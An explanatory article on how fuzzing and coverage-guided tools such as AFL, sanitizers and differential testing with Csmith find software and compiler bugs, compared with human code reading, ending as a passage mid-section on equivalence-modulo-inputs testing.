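# Fuzzing and automated testing compared with human comprehension for finding software flaws

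## What a software flaw is and the ways of looking for one

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating large numbers of inputs, running a program on each and checking for failures. It requires almost no knowledge of the program. The older alternative is to read the code to the point of comprehension, which means understanding why it behaves as it does well enough to predict a flaw before running anything. Programmers and security researchers use both methods. Whether automation finds far more flaws, as they commonly claim, depends a good deal on the kind of flaw.

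### Bugs, inputs and states

A bug is any departure from what a program should do. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use. Under the definition in NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a weakness qualifies for the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities, only if exploiting it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. The list had more than 230,000 entries as of 2025, according to IEEE. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024) describes a vulnerability as a chain of weaknesses, each causing the next, that typically begins with a defect in the code or the specification and ends in an error that lets an attacker in.

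It does not take much code to start such a chain. This loop comes from cb, a UNIX program that tidies the layout of other programs:

```
while ((cc = getch()) != c) {
    string[j++] = cc;
```

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) printed this loop in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* to illustrate one of the most common mistakes they found. The loop reads a character, stores it in the next cell of an array called `string`, and repeats until it reads a certain closing character. It never compares `j`, the position in the array, with the array's length. If the array fills up before the closing character arrives, the program writes past the end, over whatever is stored there. This is a memory-safety bug, a read or write outside the memory a program is allowed to use.

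A logic bug, by contrast, breaks the program's intended rules without crashing it. Azad (2024), in *Finding vulnerabilities by fuzzing, dynamic and static analysis*, a guest lecture at Stanford, mentions a save button that doesn't save the file and a firewall designed with a fixed administrator password. The password is clearly a vulnerability, even though the firewall may run for years without failing.

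An input is whatever a program takes in, such as a file, keystrokes or a network message. A path is the sequence of branches the program takes on one input. In the loop above, every character adds another decision about whether to repeat the loop. The program state is everything the program holds in memory at one moment, which here includes the array, the value of `j` and the bytes just past the array's end. Azad defines most bugs as places where the running code can reach a state that doesn't correspond to any state the designer had in mind.

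A program usually has too many possible inputs, paths and states for anyone to check them all. A byte has 256 possible values, so a program that reads just 100 bytes has 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴⁰. A billion computers, each trying a million inputs a second for ten billion years, would get through roughly 3 × 10³² of them. Reading the code is no better if it means following every path, because a hundred yes-or-no branches in a row fit into a few pages and allow 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Azad's lower bound on the number of states of a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory is five billion digits long.

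Careful readers of code reason about many inputs at once. For example, the conclusion "nothing stops `j` from passing the end of the array" covers every input that is long enough, including those nobody will ever test. But that conclusion may be false. An earlier part of the program might cut every line to a safe length, in which case there is no bug.

### Four ways of looking

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Typical error |
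|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests, including fuzzing | A working program, inputs, and a rule for recognising failure | An input on which the program fails | Missed bug |
| Static analysis | The code, without running it | A list of suspect places | False alarm, though it misses bugs too |
| Manual audit | The code, its documentation and an expert's experience | A flaw with an explanation | Missed bug |
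| Proof | The code and an exact statement of what it should do | A guarantee, or a step that resists proof | Missed bug, where the statement is itself wrong or incomplete |

A failing test is evidence that anyone can check by running the same input again, but a passing test is little evidence about any other input. According to Azad, the advantage of random testing is that it reaches a large part of the state space compared with manual work, and a very different part from the one people tend to think about when they read code.

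Static analysis is automated examination of the code. One common design follows data that an outsider controls and raises a warning when the data reaches a sensitive operation, such as a memory copy whose length the outsider has chosen. Every such tool must miss some bugs or raise some false alarms, and most do both. Azad gives the standard argument. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever reaches a certain bug. For any program P and any input, one could write a new program that runs P on that input and then triggers the bug. The new program reaches the bug exactly when P finishes, so the tool could decide whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

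In a manual audit, an expert searches for flaws by reading and reasoning. An auditor can object to the firewall's fixed password because they can consider what a firewall is for. But it is hard to tell after an audit how much of the program's behaviour the auditor considered, and a second auditor may well find different flaws.

Formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, can cover every input with certainty. Static analysis can do the same for some properties. Azad gives the example of showing that a program never follows a null pointer, one that points to nothing. Running tests cannot provide this certainty. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that their own tests were not exhaustive and that such a claim would need formal verification, which in 1989 was not yet easy to apply to large systems. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, so if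 the specification includes the fixed password, a firewall that accepts it can still be proved correct.

### Oracles and sanitizers

Running a program on a million inputs is useless without an oracle, which is what testers call a way to decide which results are wrong. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and they regard it as the part of testing that researchers have automated least well. A full specification would make an excellent oracle, but few programs have a full specification. Testers can sometimes derive a partial oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should agree and treats disagreement as a bug. When these methods fail, a person has to judge the output, which is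 slow and expensive.

The easiest oracle to use is the crash. It requires no knowledge of what the program is for, so it can't detect wrong behavior that doesn't cause a crash. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote, gives the hypothetical example of a Java compiler that responds to a program by printing the Gettysburg Address in Latin. The compiler passes the test as long as it doesn't crash or hang.

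Even a memory error doesn't always cause a crash. The characters that cb writes past the end of its array may land in memory that nothing else is using, and the program then finishes normally. To catch such errors, developers can compile a program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop it as soon as a memory error or similar fault occurs. The standard example is AddressSanitizer, whose design Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues described in *AddressSanitizer* (2012).

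The tool reserves an eighth of the program's address space as shadow memory, with one shadow byte for every eight ordinary bytes. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may access all eight bytes; a value *k* from 1 to 7 means it may access only the first *k*; a negative value means it may access none. Before each read or write, extra instructions find the shadow byte (its address is the original address divided by eight, plus a constant) and halt the program if the access is forbidden. The tool leaves a strip of forbidden memory, called a redzone, around each array or other object, so a write that goes one cell too far lands in it. When the program frees a block, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden and quarantines it for a while, so that a later attempt to use it, known as a use-after-free, also stops the program.

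LLVM's current manual page, *AddressSanitizer*, gives the example of a five-line program that allocates an array, frees it and then reads from it. The tool's report lists the lines where the program made the bad read, freed the memory and allocated it, which is most of what a programmer new to the bug needs to understand it.

The design misses some errors. A write that overshoots far enough can jump the redzone and land inside another legitimate object. A freed block leaves quarantine once the program has freed enough other memory, and later uses of that block can then go undetected. False alarms are a smaller problem. Serebryany and colleagues reported none after fixing some early ones, and LLVM's documentation warns of them mainly for a check added later, which looks for overflows inside containers. In 2012 the sanitizer slowed programs by 73% on average and used 3.4 times the memory; LLVM's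 documentation now puts the typical slowdown at a factor of two. The developers of the Chromium browser found over 300 previously unknown bugs with it in the first ten months, 210 of them uses of freed memory. A sanitizer only checks code that runs, so something else has to supply the inputs. At Chromium this was mostly the existing test suite and fuzzing.

### Miller's experiment

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) classifies fuzzers by how much of the program they observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. A grey-box fuzzer also collects some information during each run that takes little computation to gather, usually which parts of the code the input reached. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic in full, for example by symbolic execution, which runs the program on unknowns instead of values and solves for inputs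 that take a chosen path. Observing more of the program takes more time per input, and *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes* (2026) recommends grey-box fuzzing as a compromise for large and complex applications.

The first fuzzer was purely black-box. One night in the early autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, who taught at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was logged in to his office computer over a telephone line. Rain had affected the line, and stray characters kept getting into what he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed programs, including text editors and other basic tools. He offered the puzzle as a project in that term's graduate course on operating systems. Three teams tried it, and one, made up of Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, succeeded.

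Their program, fuzz, produced random characters, and a script fed these to one UNIX utility after another. Editors and similar programs take their input from a live terminal, so the team wrote a second tool, ptyjig, to pass the characters through a simulated one. Testers would now call ptyjig a harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The team tested the non-interactive utilities with twelve kinds of input, which were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long, with or without unprintable characters, and with or without zero bytes. A utility failed if it crashed or hung and passed otherwise, even if its output made no sense.

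Miller and colleagues tested 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX, although on one version they ran only a single program. On the other six, the share of utilities that crashed or hung ranged from 24.5% (12 of 49, on IBM's AIX) to 33.3% (25 of 75, on a Hewlett-Packard system). Most of these systems descended from the same Berkeley code, so the six figures are not independent. The AIX figure is perhaps the most informative, because AIX was a commercial release that had already undergone product testing.

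The first journal to receive the paper rejected it, and one reviewer suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. *Communications of the ACM* published it in 1990. Random testing was not new, as UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* acknowledges. The method was distinctive because it combined unstructured random input with such a crude oracle, which made it easy to automate and to compare across systems. For *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), Miller, Zhang and Heymann ran the basic tools again on Linux, FreeBSD and MacOS. According to the textbook, many of the bugs they found were of the same types as before.

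The team crashed these utilities without needing to understand them, and for some they did not even have the source code. They later traced the crashes to their causes, which in one case led to a further discovery. The random string `!o%8f` had crashed a version of csh, a program that reads and carries out typed commands. The team found that csh copied the unrecognised command into an error message, then passed the message to a printing routine that treats a percent sign as the start of a formatting instruction. With this knowledge, they wrote a second string by hand, `!o%888888888f`, which instructs the routine to pad a number to 888,888,888 characters. This string, which no random test had produced, hung most versions of csh.

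People who study AI models also have reason to ask how much understanding it takes to find flaws. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a large language model, rather than a programmer writing them, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. Researchers can search for inputs that make the model misbehave, which they call red-teaming. They can also try to explain its behaviour by the computations inside it, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They disagree about how far red-teaming can go without such explanations, and software developers have faced a similar question since at least 1988.

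## How coverage feedback finds bugs without understanding the program

Random characters like those from Miller's fuzz rarely get far into a program that expects a particular format. An image viewer, for example, checks the first few bytes of a file and rejects almost all random input. In *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski calls fuzzing "relatively shallow" for this reason and says that blind mutation cannot reach some vulnerabilities.

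Michal Zalewski, then an engineer at Google, wrote the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) in 2013. AFL changes its inputs blindly, but unlike Miller's tool, it records which parts of the program each input reached and further mutates the inputs that reached new parts. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a 2026 survey, credits AFL's success with setting off a generation of research.

### The loop

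AFL puts its seed corpus, which may be a single file, into a queue. It then repeats these steps until someone stops it:

1. Choose an input from the queue.
2. Change it slightly. Early changes are systematic: flip bits, add or subtract small integers, or write in a value that often causes trouble, such as the largest possible integer. Later ones stack several random changes or join parts of two inputs.
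3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. If the program crashes, save the input as a finding.
5. Otherwise, compare the record of this run with the records of earlier runs. If it contains anything new, add the changed input to the queue. If not, throw the input away.

The record is about edges. A basic block is a stretch of code with no branch inside it, and an edge is a step from one block to the next. When AFL compiles a program, it inserts a few instructions at every branch point. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which Zalewski wrote and the volunteers behind AFL's successor now host, explains what they do. Each block gets a random number at compile time, and AFL keeps an array of 65,536 one-byte counters. When the program steps from block A to block B, the inserted code adds one to the counter at this position:

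```
position = B xor (A / 2, rounded down)
```

A and B are the two blocks' numbers. Xor (exclusive-or) compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

Suppose block A is numbered 12 (binary 1100) and block B is numbered 10 (binary 1010). The edge from A to B combines B with half of A, so its value is 10 xor 6, which is 12. The edge from B to A has the value 12 xor 5, which is 9. Without the halving, both edges would have the value 6, and every block that jumps directly back to itself would produce 0. The formula in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* (Zalewski, 2014) had no halving, so that early version gave both directions the same value.

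Two edges sometimes share a counter, so AFL can miss a new edge if it has already seen the other one. According to the white paper, about 7% of edges collide in a program with 10,000 branches and 30% in one with 50,000. A bigger array would have fewer collisions, but this one is small enough for AFL to check in microseconds after each run.

AFL also records roughly how often each edge ran. It sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. AFL treats an input as new if it puts an edge's count in a bucket not seen before for that edge. It therefore queues an input that takes a loop from one pass to two, but not one that takes it from 47 to 48. For most programs the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. Only 10–30% of them are there because of a new edge, and the rest are there because of a changed count.

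For example, if the array in cb from the previous section held 200 characters, AFL would keep inputs that ran the loop 2, 3, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 times. Coverage would give no further feedback between 128 and the overflow at 201, but a single mutation could close that gap by inserting a block of text.

AFL keeps an input if it reaches a new edge or puts an edge's execution count in a new bucket. It discards an input that takes a new path if earlier inputs have already covered every edge and bucket along it. Zalewski chose this deliberately, because even a short program can have so many paths that a fuzzer keeping one input for each would never stop adding to its queue.

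### Four nested comparisons

The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a function that crashes only on inputs beginning with `bad!`. It tests the four characters one at a time, and each test sits inside the one before:

```
if byte 1 is 'b':
    if byte 2 is 'a':
        if byte 3 is 'd':
            if byte 4 is '!':
                crash
```

With 256 possible values for each byte, a fuzzer that tries four random bytes at a time, with no feedback, needs this many tries on average:

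256 × 256 × 256 × 256 = 2³² = 4,294,967,296

With feedback, the first input that starts with `b` reaches the second comparison. That is a new edge, so the input goes into the queue, and the fuzzer now only has to find an `a` to go after the `b`. Each byte takes 256 tries on average:

256 + 256 + 256 + 256 = 1,024

At a thousand runs a second, the blind search takes about 50 days and the guided one takes about a second. The one-second estimate assumes that the fuzzer always works on its newest input and always changes the right byte. If it also has to pick one of the four positions at random, each step takes 1,024 tries and the whole search takes 4,096, or about four seconds.

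The textbook's own trial progressed more slowly than this arithmetic implies. Starting from the word `good`, a fuzzer without feedback ran 30,000 inputs and reached only the second comparison, with `bo`. Given the same number of inputs, a fuzzer with feedback stored `bo`, then `baof`, then `bad4u`, which reached the fourth comparison but didn't trigger the crash. This fuzzer usually makes several changes at once, which tends to spoil letters that are already right, and it picks old inputs as often as new ones. The Fuzzing Book reports only one run of each fuzzer, so the exact size of the difference doesn't mean much.

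Coverage feedback can guide this search only if the program tests the four bytes separately. If one instruction compared all four at once, an input with three correct bytes would produce the same coverage as an input with none, and the fuzzer would again have to search among 2³² possible values.

### A JPEG from the word "hello"

Programs that read real file formats make many small, separate checks. In his 2014 blog post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, Zalewski describes using AFL to fuzz djpeg, a utility that reads JPEG images, starting from a text file that contained only the word "hello". The utility rejected the file because it started with the wrong bytes.

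Within about a millisecond, AFL had set the first byte to hexadecimal ff. The utility still rejected the file, but its code took a slightly different path, so AFL stored the input. From that input, it soon set the second byte to d8. Every JPEG begins with these two bytes, and djpeg now reported that the file ended too early. After several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, AFL had put together the tables and markers that make up a valid image. The first one appeared after about six hours on an eight-core computer. It was blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. Starting from that image, AFL quickly produced a range of more interesting pictures.

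Zalewski had not adapted AFL to images or to this library, and wrote that he was surprised it worked. He also called it an extreme and not necessarily practical example, since anyone testing djpeg could start from a real photograph.

### Experiments with the feedback switched off

The white paper reports two experiments on GNU patch, a program that applies a file of edits to another file. In the first, AFL started from a dummy text file. In the second, it started from a valid file of edits and could make only simple, systematic changes such as flipping bits in order. The figures are the numbers of distinct edges AFL reached.

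| What AFL kept | From a dummy text file | From a valid file of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file only, no fuzzing | 163 | 717 |
| Nothing (blind fuzzing) | 265 | 1,409 |
| Inputs that reached new blocks | 1,130 | 1,649 |
| Inputs that reached new edges | 2,070 | 1,734 |
| Inputs with new edges or new counts | 2,597 | 2,040 |

Starting from the dummy file, blind fuzzing added 102 edges and AFL's full method added 2,434, or 24 times as many. The blind run got as far as the first four bytes of a valid header, while the guided run produced a file containing four separate edits. Starting from a valid file, the ratio was only 1.9. The simpler mutations in the second experiment may partly explain the smaller ratio, but the main reason is probably that the valid file already contained most of the syntax that the fuzzer would otherwise have had to discover through feedback.

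The tool's author ran these tests on only one program, and they provide much more evidence about edges than about bugs. In the second experiment, the full method found one crash and the other methods found none, which is too few crashes to draw a conclusion.

*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer for programs that run partly on a graphics processor. An ordinary fuzzer records only the edges that run on the main processor, but cuFuzz can also record edges on the graphics processor. Recording these helped it reach 9% to 289% more of the graphics-processor edges in several of Nvidia's libraries. It made no difference on the open-source benchmarks, because their graphics code was simple and the edges on the main processor already gave a good indication of what was running on the graphics processor.

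Fuzzers that cover more edges tend to find more bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work by Böhme and others in which the number of bugs found rose roughly in proportion to the code explored. It also cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew with the logarithm of time. At that rate, each equal gain in coverage takes several times as long as the one before.

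### Deciding which inputs get more attempts

AFL spends much of its time retesting the same few paths, because most mutated inputs end up on them. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury observed this in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (2016) and set out to reduce the waste. With an image library, for example, perhaps 90% of the mutations of a valid image end in the code that rejects bad files. For an invalid image, the figure might be 99.999%.

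The energy of a stored input is the number of mutations a fuzzer makes from it each time it chooses that input. If one mutation has probability *p* of reaching a certain new path, the fuzzer needs 1/*p* mutations on average to reach it. AFL often makes about 80,000, which takes about a minute. That is far too many if *p* is one in a thousand and too few if *p* is one in a million, and nobody knows *p* in advance.

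AFLFast, a modified version of the fuzzer AFL, starts by making only a few mutated copies of each input. It increases the number exponentially each time it selects that input again, up to a fixed limit, and makes fewer copies of inputs whose path many others have already taken. In eight 24-hour runs on GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, AFLFast found three vulnerabilities that AFL missed and found six others up to 14 times sooner than AFL did.

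The new schedule changed the order and amount of work but not the mutations, so Böhme and colleagues expected AFL to find the same vulnerabilities eventually. A later fuzzer, FairFuzz, does alter the mutations. According to the 2026 survey, it identifies branches that few stored inputs reach and favours changes that keep the program near them. Both improvements rely on frequency counts and need no information about what a branch is for.

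### Internal access without comprehension

After each run, AFL has the input, its size, the time the run took, whether the program crashed, and the array of counts. It also has its queue and a combined record of the counts from earlier runs. It has no information about what any branch is for, what any variable means, what the program is supposed to do or why it crashed. Even the block numbers are arbitrary, so recompiling the program with different random numbers would change only which edges collide. AFL doesn't need the source code either, because it can run a compiled program inside an emulator and insert its instructions there.

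AFL monitors the program's internal execution on every run, often thousands of times a second, but it has no understanding of the code that would let anyone predict a flaw before running it. Miller's fuzz had neither internal access nor understanding, since it detected only whether a utility crashed or hung, while a person who reads code carefully has both. When AFL finds a crash, a developer still has to work out the cause.

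AFL picks up some of the structure of its inputs without learning what it means. If flipping any byte in a short run of bytes always changes the program's path in the same way, those bytes are probably a keyword that the program looks for, and AFL saves them to use in other inputs. Gutmann (2016) gave AFL a key file in PKCS #15, a format for storing cryptographic keys, and was surprised to end up stepping through the code that handles PGP keyrings, which have a completely different format. AFL had mutated the key file into a PGP keyring with valid syntax but meaningless contents.

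The fuzzer relies mostly on Zalewski's understanding of programs in general. In the white paper, he assumes, for instance, that vulnerabilities have more to do with unexpected steps between blocks of code than with reaching a new block. A designer can build that assumption into a fuzzer once and then run the fuzzer on thousands of programs without reading them.

### How much it has found

Google's OSS-Fuzz service applies coverage-guided fuzzing to open-source software, continuously running AFL++ and two other fuzzers with sanitizers. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that in its first five months the service processed 10 trillion inputs a day and found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. If it kept up that rate throughout, it processed more than a trillion inputs for each bug it found.

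Google's *OSS-Fuzz* service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025, the date of the latest detailed total on its page. It was running on 1,320 projects by August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts its false-alarm rate near zero, which is plausible because the service reports failures that occurred when it ran the program.

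Google tests the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with a coverage-guided fuzzer called syzkaller. An automated service, syzbot, builds new versions of the kernel, runs syzkaller on them and emails the results to developers. Syzbot has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017, according to *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025).

In July 2026 a kernel developer wrote in the mailing-list thread *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* that the vast majority of syzbot's reports concern problems outside any threat model that the developer or their managers care about. Handa (2026) objected in the same thread that a minor bug in one part of the kernel can stop the fuzzer from discovering a critical one elsewhere. Both may be right, since a fuzzer can detect a crash without measuring how much the failure matters.

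The totals come from whole systems, so they don't measure how much coverage feedback contributed. Sanitizers detect many of the failures, and people wrote most of the harnesses. The totals do show that developers can find tens of thousands of bugs without first knowing why each one exists.

### Dangerous inputs that reach nothing new

Coverage feedback works when the steps towards a bug go through new edges or new counts. Some bugs have no such steps. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a web server that divides by `FRAME_SIZE * 2 - padding`, where the sender of the request chooses the padding. `FRAME_SIZE` is 2,156, so a padding of 4,312 makes the divisor zero and crashes the server. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without finding the bug.

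A padding of 4,311 is only one away from the value that makes the divisor zero, but it runs exactly the same edges as a padding of 7, so AFL would discard it. If the padding can be any 32-bit number, a random guess has a 1 in 2³² chance of being right, the same odds as the blind search for `bad!`. A person who reads the line and asks when the divisor could be zero can solve for 4,312 directly.

Edge coverage can also miss differences in the order of events. GitHub describes a program that passes data through a series of plugins, each of which changes some shared variables. Running the plugins in a different order can leave the program in a very different state while covering the same edges. AFL++ has an option to also record the last few blocks before each edge. This distinguishes some of these cases but gives the fuzzer many more combinations to cover.

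In *From Coverage to Causes*, Ganguly and Menzies (2025) measured how often this kind of loss happens in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They collected 160 JavaScript programs that had triggered real vulnerabilities in V8 and about 3,000 harmless ones. Then they went through the collection, keeping a program only if it added coverage, as a fuzzer would. Over ten runs, this rule kept an average of about 22% of the dangerous programs, or roughly 35 of the 160. It kept about 1,400 of the harmless ones, nearly half.

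One of the dangerous programs is a short function that calls itself endlessly. The deep recursion makes V8 replace the function's code while it is still running. A faulty check then leaves the wrong type of value in memory, and the engine crashes when it next frees unused memory. Ganguly and Menzies argue that a fuzzer could cover everything in the function with one shallow run and would then discard mutations that only deepened the recursion, even though those lead to the crash.

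A fuzzer would not necessarily miss the other 78% of these bugs, because it saves any input that crashes the program, whether or not that input reaches a new edge. Some of the 160 programs probably also resemble each other, and the second of two similar programs adds no coverage. The experiment is better evidence about near misses, the inputs that come close to a crash without causing one. A fuzzer has to keep some of these to reach the crash, and in this collection new coverage was worse than chance at identifying dangerous inputs.

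A memory-safety bug had probably been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two decades. Google said one reason it went unnoticed for so long is that running every line of a function doesn't guarantee that the function is free of bugs, since the same line can behave differently when the program is in another state (The Hacker News, 2024).

To find the division bug, GitHub suggests rewarding inputs that produce new values as well as those that reach new edges. A tester divides a variable's range into intervals and makes the program take a different branch for each, so the fuzzer keeps any input that puts the variable in a new interval. Doing this for every variable would create far too many branches, so the tester has to choose variables that an attacker controls and that feed into a risky operation. GitHub says this choice depends mostly on experience.

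## Differential testing of C compilers, including a verified one

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. If the compiler crashes, the programmer knows at once. But it can also finish normally and produce a program that does the wrong thing, which is a miscompilation. The version of the GCC compiler that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a function with this body:

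```
signed char x = 1;
unsigned char y = 255;
return x > y;
```

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a compiler bug they found by generating C programs at random. A function that checked whether 1 is greater than 255 should have returned 0, but the compiled version returned 1.

Crash oracles and sanitizers miss a bug like this because nothing crashes or accesses forbidden memory. Programmers also have trouble tracing such bugs. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, point out that popular compilers are reliable enough to be among the last things a programmer suspects. A miscompilation can break even a program whose source code has been proved correct.

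### Several compilers as an oracle

In differential testing, which William McKeeman named in 1998, a tester compiles the same program with several compilers, runs the results and compares their output. The C standard determines what a valid program should compute, so if two outputs differ, at least one compiler has a bug. With three or more compilers, the tester can suspect those in the minority. The method also works with a single compiler at different optimisation levels, since optimisation should not change a program's output.

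The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, but the vote fails if most of the compilers make the same mistake. This worry was reasonable because Knight and Leveson had found, in an earlier experiment, many shared errors in programs that different people wrote to the same specification. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They attribute this to most compiler bugs being in code that works on an internal form of the program, and this form differs a lot between compilers. They acknowledge that they would not have noticed a mistake that every compiler shared.

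### Why the test programs must avoid undefined behaviour

Undefined behaviour is any operation for which the C standard places no requirement on the result, such as reading outside an array or overflowing a signed integer. If a program performs one, the compiler may translate the program in any way at all. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, in *CSMITHEDGE*, give an example in which `x` is a signed 32-bit integer:

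```
if (x * x < 0) printf("Overflow!\n");
```

Suppose `x` is 1,000,000. Its square is 10¹², which doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which represent −727,379,968. When Even-Mendoza and colleagues compiled the code with GCC 7.5.0 or LLVM 11 without optimisation, it printed the message. At higher optimisation levels it printed nothing. An optimising compiler may assume that a signed integer never overflows, and therefore that a square is never negative, so it can delete the whole line. A tester who compared the two outputs would report a compiler bug, although neither result is one.

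The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. A random program is useless for detecting miscompilations if its output depends on any of these behaviours. Most of the work in building a compiler fuzzer is avoiding them while still generating programs complicated enough to trigger compiler bugs.

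### How Csmith writes a program

Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built, is itself a C++ program of about 40,000 lines. It first invents some data types and then writes functions piece by piece:

1. Pick a kind of statement or expression at random, using a table of probabilities, and reject anything that isn't allowed at that point.
2. Pick the variables or functions that it uses, or create new ones.
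3. Work out what each pointer could now point to, and which variables the new code could read or change.
4. Keep the new code if it passes a set of safety checks. Otherwise discard it and try again.

Csmith ends each program it generates with code that combines the final values of the global variables into one number, a checksum, and prints it. The tester only has to compare this number across compilers.

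Loops make the safety checks harder because a line that uses a pointer may be safe on the first pass and unsafe on the second, if a later line in the loop has set the pointer to null. Csmith therefore analyses each loop again once it is complete and deletes code from the end until the program is safe. For arithmetic, it adds checks that run with the program. It replaces `a + b` with a call to a small function that returns `a` if the addition would overflow and the sum otherwise.

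Csmith's designers built a lot of knowledge about C into it, so the programs it generates pass a compiler's grammar checks. The designers also tuned 80 probabilities by hand and made Csmith generate patterns they thought compilers were likely to get wrong, such as loops over every element of an array. They did not need to know where any particular compiler was faulty.

### What three years of testing found

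Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. They tested 11 compilers, several of them in routine use for safety-critical embedded systems. Every compiler both crashed and silently miscompiled valid code, and the five commercial ones each did both within a few hours. The researchers estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers* (Yang, 2014) reports that after 4.25 years Csmith had found more than 450 bugs in GCC and LLVM alone.

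Of the 79 GCC bugs, 49 were in the middle end, which rewrites the program to make it faster. None were in the front end, which reads the source code. The most common cause was a mistake in a safety check, the test that decides whether a rewrite is valid.

For example, LLVM can shorten "`x` equals `c1` or `x` is less than `c2`" to "`x` is less than `c2`", as long as `c1` is less than `c2`. One version of LLVM applied this to "`x` equals 0 or `x` is less than −3" and dropped the first half, which gives the wrong answer when `x` is 0. It had checked whether 0 is less than −3 by comparing them as unsigned numbers, which treats −3 as 4,294,967,293, so the check passed. The rule was sound, and its author presumably understood it, but the code that applied it was wrong for some constants.

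Code coverage would have been a poor guide to these bugs. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58% and branch coverage from 46.26% to 47.11%, although Yang and colleagues had expected their random programs to reach parts of the compilers that the existing tests missed. Many of the bugs were probably in code that the test suite already ran, but with values that didn't trigger them.

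### The verified compiler

CompCert is an optimising compiler for a large subset of C. Its developers, led by Xavier Leroy, wrote a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program should. The proof applies to valid source programs. It did not cover the whole compiler in the versions that Yang and colleagues first tested.

Csmith found three kinds of problem in CompCert. The first silent miscompilation involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. Since `(1 && x)` is always 0 or 1, the whole expression should give 1, but CompCert 1.6 for the PowerPC processor produced code that gave 0. This bug and five others like it were in front-end code that CompCert's correctness proof did not cover. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's integer promotions and other implicit conversions.

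Two more bugs involved large amounts of stack memory on the PowerPC. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The proof relied on a mathematical description of the processor that left out this limit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject out-of-range numbers. It did, so these bugs did not silently produce a wrong program. Csmith also found a handful of crashes.

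The researchers found middle-end bugs in every compiler except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a miscompilation, after about six CPU-years of testing. CompCert still counts among the 11 compilers that miscompiled valid code because an earlier version did so.

It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to the proof. Le and colleagues note that CompCert supports only part of C and performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has less code that could go wrong. Using a different testing method, they also found a few problems in the front end and none in the verified parts.

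John Regehr, who had worked on Csmith, later tested newer versions of CompCert that did more optimisation. CompCert had gained an inliner, which replaces a call to a function with the function's code. Leroy had once told Regehr that inlining would be very difficult to handle because it changes the program's structure so much. Regehr ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 without inlining and another million through CompCert 2.1 with a lot of it. He found no miscompilations in CompCert, but the first run revealed one in GCC, which he was running with optimisations turned off as a comparison.

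GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, were therefore almost as reliable as CompCert in this test, but only with optimisation turned off, when their code ran slower than CompCert's. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisation turned on. This makes it less likely that CompCert did well just because it is simple.

In a reply to Regehr's post, Leroy wrote that Csmith had also found several cases that the back end, the part that produces machine code, did not handle, so it stopped with an internal error. These failures are compatible with the proof because it concerns the compiler's output, and a compiler that stops early produces none.

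### Testing a compiler with variants of one program

Le and colleagues found a way to test one compiler without comparing it with another. They call two programs *P* and *Q* equivalent modulo inputs if they give the same result on every input in some chosen set *I*:

*P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*

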